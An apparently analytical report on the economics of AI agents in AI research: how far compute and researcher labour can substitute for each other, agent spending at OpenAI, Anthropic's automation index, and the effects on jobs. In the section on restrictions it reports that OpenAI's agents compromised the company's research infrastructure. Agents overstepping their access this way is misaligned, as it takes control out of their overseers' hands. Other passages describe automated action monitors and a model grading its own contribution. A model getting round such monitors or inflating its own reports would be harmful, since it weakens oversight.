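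Suppose a laboratory starts with E and L both equal to 1 and equally weighted, so F is also 1. It then gets ten times as much labour but no more chips. If σ is 2, effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. If σ is 0.5, effort rises only to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8, and even infinite labour could not raise it above 2. The table shows the factor by which effort grows for other values.

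| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution matters little if a laboratory only wants to double its research labour, but a great deal if it expects agents to multiply that labour a thousandfold.

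Weighting labour and compute equally probably overstates the value of labour at a frontier laboratory. With inputs measured this way, γ equals compute's share of research spending if the laboratory minimises its costs. At MiniMax, that share was about 75%. If γ is 0.75, ten times the labour multiplies effort by 2.4 when the elasticity of substitution is 2, but by only 1.3 when it is 0.5.

### Estimating the elasticity from wages and chip prices

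Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on changes in relative prices. If a laboratory follows the allocation rule, so that the next dollar adds as much spent on staff as on compute, its compute per researcher satisfies

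ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with an elasticity σ of 2 will quadruple its compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will raise it by only 41%. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ by measuring how strongly compute per employee responded to relative prices.

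Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took some wages from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used cloud rental prices for the chips each company was probably using. They also assumed that AI did no research work before 2025.

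Their figures for research compute are the roughest. They estimated each company's training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models, then assumed that research compute was always a third of it, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity, but the estimate could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

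Whitfill and Wu measured compute in two ways. The simpler measure was the number of operations the chips perform, which gave an elasticity of 2.58 and would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But a laboratory with larger models may need larger experiments to improve them, so they also measured compute in frontier-scale experiments, dividing research compute by the compute the company used for training. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which suggests strong complements.

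They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

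Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but in the check that calculates compute prices differently, the elasticity for raw compute falls to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The evidence that compute and labour are substitutes therefore depends on how one calculates prices, as well as on how one counts compute.

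If researchers become better at using chips, their pay and their use of compute may both rise, which would look like substitution even if prices had no effect. To address this, Whitfill and Wu predicted each company's relative prices from the general level of skilled wages in its area, which the company's own research methods are unlikely to affect. The results, shown in the last row, barely changed.

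### Why the unit reverses the answer

Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Whether the price of compute appears to have fallen or risen therefore depends on whether it is measured per unit of computation or per frontier-scale experiment.

Suppose the price of compute falls by 90% while wages and the number of researchers stay the same, and the laboratory responds by using 100 times as much research compute. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies an elasticity of 2.

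Now suppose the laboratory's frontier training run has also grown 100-fold. A frontier-scale experiment takes 100 times as much computation, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs ten times as much as before. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, so the tenfold price rise has not changed the mix of inputs, which implies an elasticity of zero.

In the equation, this change of unit adds a term for training compute, T:

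ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + a constant

Whitfill and Wu point out that adding T changes the estimate of σ a great deal. This counts against the raw version, because adding T should make no difference if raw computation is the right unit. But the frontier version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute in every year, so the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in their data and they could not observe how companies adjusted it. They acknowledge that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The equation can also be checked by testing whether the coefficient on training compute equals 1 − σ, but their tables report only the coefficient on prices.

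The estimated elasticity of −0.10 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the natural reading is that the true value is zero or a little higher. A true value of −0.10 would mean that laboratories use slightly more experiments per researcher when frontier experiments become more expensive relative to researchers, which no cost-minimising company would do and the production function does not allow. The negative sign could also mean that the equation leaves out something important. At an elasticity of exactly zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra experiments adds nothing. But with the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two standard errors, the estimate is consistent with values up to about 0.7, at which ten times the labour would still more than double research effort.

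Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called these findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper. Apart from the quality of the data, their main concern is that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs. If it does, frontier-scale experiments are the better unit for measuring that compute, and the supply of chips could severely limit what agents add. Otherwise, raw computation is the better unit, and agents could add much more.

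### Can small experiments do the job?

A laboratory may not need frontier-scale experiments if it can predict their results from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu model this with a number x, which multiplies the number of experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose a laboratory's research compute equals a third of a frontier training run. It could not finish one full-size test, but if tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000 and it can run about 333. If agents made tests half that size equally informative, the laboratory could run about 667 on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, so their estimates do not account for such improvements.

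Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on how far AI could speed up AI research, relies partly on small experiments to argue that chips will be less of a limit than many economists expect. It also notes that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that research does not require researchers and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions. It does not show that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above 1, because a growing research workforce could also have made up for some of the missing experiments if the elasticity were moderately below 1.

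Small experiments can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, was 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Some improvements therefore help large models much more than small ones. A laboratory could still find these improvements by testing each idea on small models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend, but it would need more runs per idea, and the extrapolations would sometimes be wrong.

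Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laboratory needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But if it keeps its training budget the same and uses the improvement to build a better frontier model, it can't run any more experiments at frontier scale. Those experiments involve more capable models, but each still takes as much compute as before.

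Agents can also improve the choice of experiments. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from changes in the number of workers, but agents could also become more skilled or think faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but if the median is roughly right, agents with excellent judgement could greatly speed up research with the chips a laboratory already has.

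### The estimate from manufacturing

Sceptics often use an elasticity estimated for other parts of the economy. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI article that uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Giving the two inputs equal weight, Forethought calculates that unlimited labour could make AI research about six times faster. Forethought rounds one of the numbers in the formula, so its result differs from the five in the table above. The range of economic estimates it cites gives a maximum speed of about 2 to 100 times the current one.

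Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. The studies often cover changes of only about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while agents could multiply research labour many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input. AI laboratories can also learn from tiny models, whereas building miniature machines would teach a washing-machine manufacturer little. Some kinds of research depend less on chips because they need fewer experiments, and a laboratory could shift its efforts towards them.

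Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. It concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This judgement is based on conversations with researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, not on measurement. An elasticity below 1 still makes compute and labour complements. The disagreement is mostly about when the shortage of experiments would start to matter, since ten times the labour achieves nearly as much at an elasticity of 0.83 as at 1.

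Forethought's calculation also assumes equal weights for labour and compute. If compute's weight is 75%, an elasticity of 0.83 limits the speed-up to about fourfold instead of 32-fold. A thirtyfold speed-up would then require an elasticity of about 0.92, meaning that labour and compute would have to replace each other more easily than Forethought's range requires.

### The weight of compute

How much research relies on compute is easier to measure than the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They compared each model's performance with the compute it used and the skill of the researchers who built it, which they inferred from publication records. They concluded that a company doing research with deep learning would be about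 five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. Capital here means equipment, which for deep learning is mostly computing power.

Besiroglu and colleagues use a growth model with an elasticity of 1, so their result is evidence about γ rather than σ. They report that their findings hold under other elasticities, which suggests that the data do not depend strongly on the value of σ. The AI models they studied predate coding agents, and most were far smaller than today's frontier models.

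A high weight on compute can limit the benefit of cheap labour even if compute and labour are not complements. At an elasticity of 1, multiplying labour by ten multiplies research effort by 8.7 if equipment has a weight of 6%, roughly its share of spending in American academic science and engineering. The multiple falls to 5 at a weight of 30% and to 1.8 at MiniMax's 75%. A laboratory that already spends most of its research budget on chips should therefore expect modest gains from adding agents, unless the elasticity is well above 1.

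### Cheaper agents and more capable agents

So far, all research labour in L has counted as interchangeable, so enough weak agents can match any researcher. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's model divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is how much work an agent does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of all research tasks it can do.

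Tadepalli assumes that the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 in the main calculation. If agents can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest, research effort can never exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, L counts only human researchers, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and its agents can do half of the tasks. Even with unlimited agents, its effort could not exceed that of about 590 researchers, because people would still have to do the other half. If agents could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 37,000 researchers.

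Effort also cannot exceed the combined labour of people and agents. If the laboratory can only afford agents that do as much work as another 100 researchers, total effort can at most double, however many tasks the agents can do. Making agents cheaper therefore does not remove the limit set by tasks they cannot do, and a shortage of chips to run them on still limits effort when they become more capable.

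Tadepalli then asks whether efficiency and capability are improving fast enough for AI research to keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. Each needs a return above 1, which means that doubling cumulative research effort must more than double both the agent work a chip can do (efficiency) and the limit set by the human-only tasks (capability). The main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, and efficiency has the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

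The capability estimate is probably too high. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Under the paper's other assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and a model with a longer horizon on them may still show the poor research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

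The model also leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and includes only the compute that runs agents. Neither people nor agents can complete an experiment just by thinking, so including experiments would add another limit on research effort. The model counts ability beyond that of the best people only as greater efficiency, so it cannot show how much a laboratory would gain from agents that choose experiments better than any human. That gain is one of the main reasons to expect a shortage of chips to matter less.

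### A trial or survey that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories run an experiment in which they randomly assign their teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to make it cheaper.

A laboratory could choose half of its teams at random to get ten times the usual budget for agents and, in a separate draw, choose half to get ten times the usual number of chips for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between agents and chips is 1, the extra agents should multiply research effort by the same factor whether or not a team has extra chips. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, they would raise effort 1.8-fold in teams with the usual chips and 5.5-fold in teams with extra chips. With equal weights and an elasticity of 2, they would raise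 it 4.3-fold in teams with the usual chips and 2.3-fold in teams with extra chips.

Such a trial would avoid the dispute about units because every team would be working towards the same frontier model. Counting compute in frontier-scale experiments would divide every team's chips by the same number and leave the estimated elasticity unchanged. Random assignment would also address the concern that pay and compute may rise together for other reasons. But teams share their discoveries, which would make differences between them harder to detect, and the laboratory would need a common measure of progress for very different projects.

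A survey would be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers (A), with twice the compute (B), and with both doubled (C). If the elasticity is 1, A × B equals C. If researchers and compute are complements, A × B is smaller than C, and if they are substitutes, it is larger.

The differences after a doubling would be too small for managers to judge. If C is 2 and the weights are equal, A × B would be 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.1 at an elasticity of 2. Asking about ten times as much of each input would give a clearer result, because A × B would be 3.3 or 19, compared with a C of 10. Sholto Douglas's guess that ten times the compute would make Gemini research five times faster gives a B of 5. With C at 10, the inputs would then be substitutes only if ten times the researchers alone would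 more than double the speed of research. Few managers have seen a change that large, so their answers would be informed guesses.

Laboratories could use their own records to investigate whether experiments have to grow as frontier models do, which neither a single trial nor a survey would show. They could check how often improvements found in small runs held up in final training runs, and whether the smallest reliable test has grown from one generation of models to the next. If the smallest reliable test has grown as fast as the models, a laboratory will need more and more chips to make use of the same number of agents.

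## Whether agents inside the labs add to staff or replace them

A laboratory can use agents to get more out of each researcher or to manage with fewer researchers. Its spending on inference would rise in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

| Evidence | If agents mainly add to staff | If agents mainly replace staff |
|---|---|---|
| Research headcount | Grows along with agent use | Stops growing or falls while research output rises |
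| Hiring by seniority | Continues at every level | Falls first at the levels whose work agents can do |
| Pay | Rises for people who direct agents well | Falls towards the cost of an agent that does the same work |
| Agent spending per researcher | Levels off once researchers have no time to direct more agents | Keeps rising, because agents need less and less direction |
| Work that people keep | Important parts of most projects | Mostly approvals |

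Headcount is easy to misread at a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers wants to do three times as much research, and agents double what each person can do. It hires 500 people, but without agents it would have needed to hire 2,000. Its staff has grown by half, yet agents have replaced 1,500 possible hires. But the laboratory may want three times as much research only because agents have made research cheaper, in which case most of those 1,500 jobs would not have existed without agents either.

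### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agent use. At API prices, its median researcher's daily use rose from $14 in late March 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, to more than $600 in mid-August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for September, and OpenAI published October's in a second report in November. The table converts these figures to annual amounts, assuming 250 working days.

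| 2026 | Median, per day | Median, per year | 90th percentile, per day | 90th percentile, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | $150,000 | over $7,000 | $1.75 million |
| September | $1,500 | $375,000 | $11,000 | $2.75 million |
| October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The median researcher's agents cost 10% of that in August and 40% by October. Agents for a researcher at the 90th percentile cost nearly four times the average stock pay. If the median cost kept growing at October's rate of 62% a month, it would reach about $1.6 million a year by December.

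These figures use API prices, and OpenAI's own cost could be much lower. If it were a third of the API price, the October median would be $200,000 a year. The annual figures assume 250 days of use, which may be too few because agents can also run at weekends. Counting all 365 days would raise each figure by 46%. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median for people who run experiments could differ.

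The heaviest users spend about ten times as much as the median researcher. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them more hesitantly. The spending ratio fell from almost 12 in August to about 7 in September, then rose to nearly 10 in October. OpenAI says the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which is true since September, but the median researcher has caught up a little since August.

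Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that this spending was doubling every month. That estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through the period. Some of the growth may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or doubled about every five and a half months. If spending keeps doubling every month, it will soon outgrow that supply, and agents will then need chips that now serve customers or run experiments.

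To justify $2,400 a day at API prices, the median researcher's agents have to do four hours of work that would otherwise cost $600 an hour. The agents of a researcher who uses $23,000 a day have to do about 38 hours, or a day's work for nearly five colleagues. If the true cost is a third of the API price, the agents have to do an hour and 20 minutes of work for the median researcher and 13 hours for the heavy user.

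The agents do run for that long. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time, 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work, and not finished research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, up from 0.5 in May, and that more than a tenth of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) specifies that the 5.7 is per calendar day. For someone who works five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per workday, more than twice the August figure.

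It's harder to tell how much of this running time is useful. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agents' output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August. Code shipped per active contributor rose only "several-fold", even compared with the period before 2025. Agents do much useful work that never becomes shipped code, such as watching training runs, but a gap this large suggests that additional tokens add much less than the earlier ones did.

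October's spending also raises the estimate of how much research compute agents use. On August's figures, agents used roughly 9% of OpenAI's research compute if their use is valued at API prices, or 3% if it is valued at a third of those prices. If average use has since grown about 3.3-fold, as it has at the 90th percentile, these shares would be about 30% and 10%. The estimate still rests on guesses about average use and the number of staff, but it is one reason to think that agents may now displace a noticeable number of experiments.

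### Restrictions unrelated to price

For part of 2026, safety rules limited what researchers could do with agents and models, whatever the price. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training (containers are closed-off environments in which software runs) after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI says most of the runs on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6 were meant to test the new safety measures.

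The restrictions changed which models and environments researchers could use. They did not stop agent use in general, as researchers' spending on agents grew quickly over the same summer. The drop in compute therefore does not show by itself that the runs were no longer worth their cost. Any comparison of agent use before and after July has to account for the new rules as well as for prices and better models.

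The restrictions also increased demand for people. OpenAI's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, because it hired new staff and moved existing researchers to this work. It says growth picked up significantly after its response to the July incident. More people did this work because there was more of it to do, so the increase is little evidence of whether agents can do it.

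### How much research Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures automation by the kind of work agents do, not by what they cost. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

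To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages for July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

The most obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own model does the grading. Nobody outside the company has checked whether the model overrates its own contribution, and using a separate copy would not remove a bias that both copies share.

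The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly the work changed. If Claude could do 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August, and the line between "collaborates" and "leads" were at 50%, many tasks would cross it after a modest improvement. Anthropic's actual line depends on how much supervision a task needs, but any fixed threshold can have this effect.

Agents can raise the index by doing new work, without replacing anyone. If they make it cheap to run a thousand extra checks that no laboratory would have paid people to do, those checks count as work that Claude leads. People's share of the work then falls, even though they do as much as before.

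Even if people once did every task in the index, agents that lead 26% of those tasks don't replace 26% of jobs, because researchers still have to supervise the agents. If supervising a task takes a fifth of the time that doing it would, the agents save about 21% of researchers' hours, and each researcher could do about 1.26 times as much.

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That is nearly six agents for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. If the agents run around the clock, they add up to 17 agent-workdays per employee per calendar day, about three times OpenAI's October figure for researchers. The two companies may count agents differently, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic has automated more.

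People could not read everything that 30,000 agents do. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people see about 50 of those. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, not bad research, so somebody still has to judge the results. But they show that a company can automate much of its supervision too.

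### Which tasks people keep

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a list of more than 60 tasks in frontier AI research, which researchers led by Joe Kwon proposed so that laboratories could track which tasks remain unautomated. OpenAI's success rates for agents working alone partly show which tasks those are. The table combines broad categories with some specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
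|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

Agents succeed least often on software that runs finished models, where three out of four attempts fail, even though a lab can check much of this work automatically. A task can therefore be hard for agents even when it is easy to check, though automatic checks make failed attempts less wasteful.

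Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If a typical task would take a person three hours in the shorter group and six in the longer, each attempt at October's success rates saves an average of 1.4 hours on the shorter task and 2.1 on the longer, before subtracting the time spent checking the work. Delegating the longer task therefore saves more time despite its lower success rate, as long as checking it takes no more than about 40 minutes longer.

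People still supply most of the main ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas in both models.

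These interviews rely on memory, and people may give themselves too much credit. The interviews also cover only ideas that ended up in a model, so they leave out any help agents may have given researchers in discarding bad ones.

### Headcount and job postings

Staff numbers at the labs have grown along with agent use. Anthropic's headcount rose about 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, while its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, its compute spending per employee grows about 1.5-fold a year.

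Much of the labs' hiring is for jobs outside research. When Epoch AI analysed job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic in March 2026, the largest category at both companies was sales and marketing. OpenAI also had 21 openings for work on its own chips. Epoch AI cautions that a posting shows which role a company wants to fill but not how many people it will hire. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none.

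Total headcount could hide a freeze on hiring junior researchers. A lab that added 500 salespeople and cut 100 research jobs would still appear to be growing. A research layoff alone would be weak evidence that agents are replacing staff, because companies drop projects for many reasons. It would be stronger evidence if a lab stopped hiring for one kind of work just as its agents became good at it, but kept hiring for other kinds.

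Laboratories recruit some people for knowledge they do not want to leave to a model. In July 2026, Anthropic was hiring specialists in particular harms to test its systems, with pay in the mid to upper $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). By October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about twice that much at API prices. Anthropic was evidently willing to pay for human expertise in a field where a mistake could do great harm, but these few jobs don't show what it is doing with its other research staff.

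### How much faster research has become

If agents make researchers more productive, research should also speed up. Most estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies a researcher's output, come from asking staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. In a smaller survey about the same model, only one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three more months of work on its harness. One changed answer in the smaller survey would move either share by more than five percentage points.

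METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The best-known example is a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The result is little evidence about the effect of today's much better agents, but people could make the same kind of mistake when judging them.

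METR has since found it difficult to repeat the trial. Its 2026 follow-up suggested a speed-up, but many programmers were no longer willing to do certain tasks without AI. The remaining tasks were probably the ones AI helped with least, so the follow-up may have understated the benefit.

METR has also tried to measure how fast a whole laboratory is progressing, and spent 11 weeks on a review inside Anthropic, according to Infobae, which cites the news site The Defiant. METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

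Anthropic was already adding people and chips quickly in the earlier period, so the pace METR used for comparison includes some of their effect. This helps explain why so little of the acceleration came from other causes, even though the company's staff nearly tripled in a year.

Each person's output could rise fourfold while the pace of research rises only 1.7-fold, because compute also limits progress. If labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, and labour has a weight of 38%, quadrupling labour raises research effort 1.7-fold. With a labour weight of 25%, which is closer to labour's share of spending at the Chinese companies, it raises effort only 1.4-fold. The staff may still have overestimated their own output, but the smaller rise in the overall pace doesn't prove that they did.

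OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount or, in answer to a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output depended only on its number of people, the headcount answer would mean that six people with agents achieve as much as ten without, a 1.67-fold uplift.

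Taking chips into account lowers this estimate. Suppose again that the elasticity is 1, so effort is E^γ × L^(1−γ). If losing 40% of staff is as bad as losing 30% of compute, then

0.6^(1−γ) = 0.7^γ

This gives compute a weight of about 59% and labour 41%. A team that lost 40% of its people would then lose only about 19% of its output, so the agents would be worth a 1.23-fold increase in output. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on two medians from hypothetical questions, but it suggests that agents could replace many colleagues without making research much faster.

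The answers also allow a rough comparison of the agents' value with their cost. If a colleague is worth her pay of $1.2 million a year, 40% of a colleague is worth $480,000. The median researcher's agents cost $600,000 a year in October at API prices, or $200,000 at a third of those prices, so they justify their cost if OpenAI can run them for less than 80% of the API price. But the respondents did not have to pay for the agents or dismiss anyone, and people give less careful answers when nothing is at stake.

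### Why demand for researchers could rise or fall

When agents take over part of a job, the rest of it can become more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of her time on coding and analysis and completes four projects a year. If agents do all of that work, she can complete ten. If each project is worth $500,000, she now produces $5 million a year instead of $2 million. After the laboratory pays $600,000 for the agents, $4.4 million remains, more than twice what she produced before, so the laboratory should want to hire more people like her.

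Whether agents add to staff or replace them depends on whether a laboratory has enough good projects and enough chips to test them. If a laboratory can test only 400 projects a year, and agents raise each researcher's output from 4 projects a year to 10, it needs 40 researchers instead of 100. The same agents can therefore increase hiring at a laboratory with plenty of chips and reduce it at one with few. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the constraint at Anthropic has moved to the people who review code. A shortage of reviewers makes good reviewers more valuable, at least until agents can review code too.

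Partial automation can also be cheaper than full automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat the share of a task that a company automates as a choice. If C(s) is the cost of automating a share s of the task, and W is what people would charge for the whole task, the company tries to minimise

C(s) + (1 − s)W

It should automate more as long as the next bit of automation costs less than the labour it saves. C(s) tends to rise steeply near the end, because making a model almost perfect costs far more than making it good. In this invented example, people would charge $1,000 for the whole task:

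| Share automated | Cost of AI | Cost of people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 80% | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 95% | $150 | $50 | $200 |
| 100% | $600 | $0 | $600 |

Full automation would save the company $400 compared with using people alone, but having people do the last 5% would save it $800. The company would still need far fewer hours of labour, so partial automation does not protect every job.

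Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that computer vision could help with, and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurately each task had to be done. They estimated that an individual company could profitably automate about 11% of what it paid people for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The figure rose sharply when many users split the cost of developing a system. Frontier labs are closer to that situation, because they have already paid to develop their models and can use them for thousands of tasks, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to AI research. The general argument for partial automation still applies, since the last part of a research task often requires judgement that agents lack.

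The economist Pascual Restrepo argues that once AI can do a piece of work, the wage for that work cannot stay above the cost of the compute needed to do it. Suppose an agent needs $300 of compute, including failed attempts, to do work that takes a person an hour. A laboratory would still pay an engineer $150 an hour to do it, but it would not pay a researcher $600. If the compute cost fell to $100, the engineer would also have to accept lower pay or do other work.

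The cap depends on the opportunity cost of chips, so a chip shortage protects wages. If chips became so valuable for experiments that an hour of the agent's work cost $1,000, both the engineer and the researcher would be cheaper than the agent. People would then do work that agents could do, because the chips were worth more in experiments.

The cap applies only to work that agents can do to the same standard. It may already matter for monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time. It doesn't yet matter for choosing research directions, because agents can't reliably match the best people at this, however much compute they use. A researcher who does both can therefore become more valuable even as the value of an hour spent on monitoring falls. In discussing risk, METR similarly says that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

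### Junior and senior researchers

Agents are closest to taking over the work that labs normally give to junior staff. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Reproducing a published result is another typical task for a beginner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test, CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to confirm its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and solved nearly the whole test fifteen months later.

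The comparison also applies to experienced engineers. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. That engineer might cost $1.2 million a year, about twice as much as the median researcher's agents in October. But the poll covered only help with a researcher's own work. It left out the value of an engineer who maintains a system that everyone depends on and takes responsibility when it fails.

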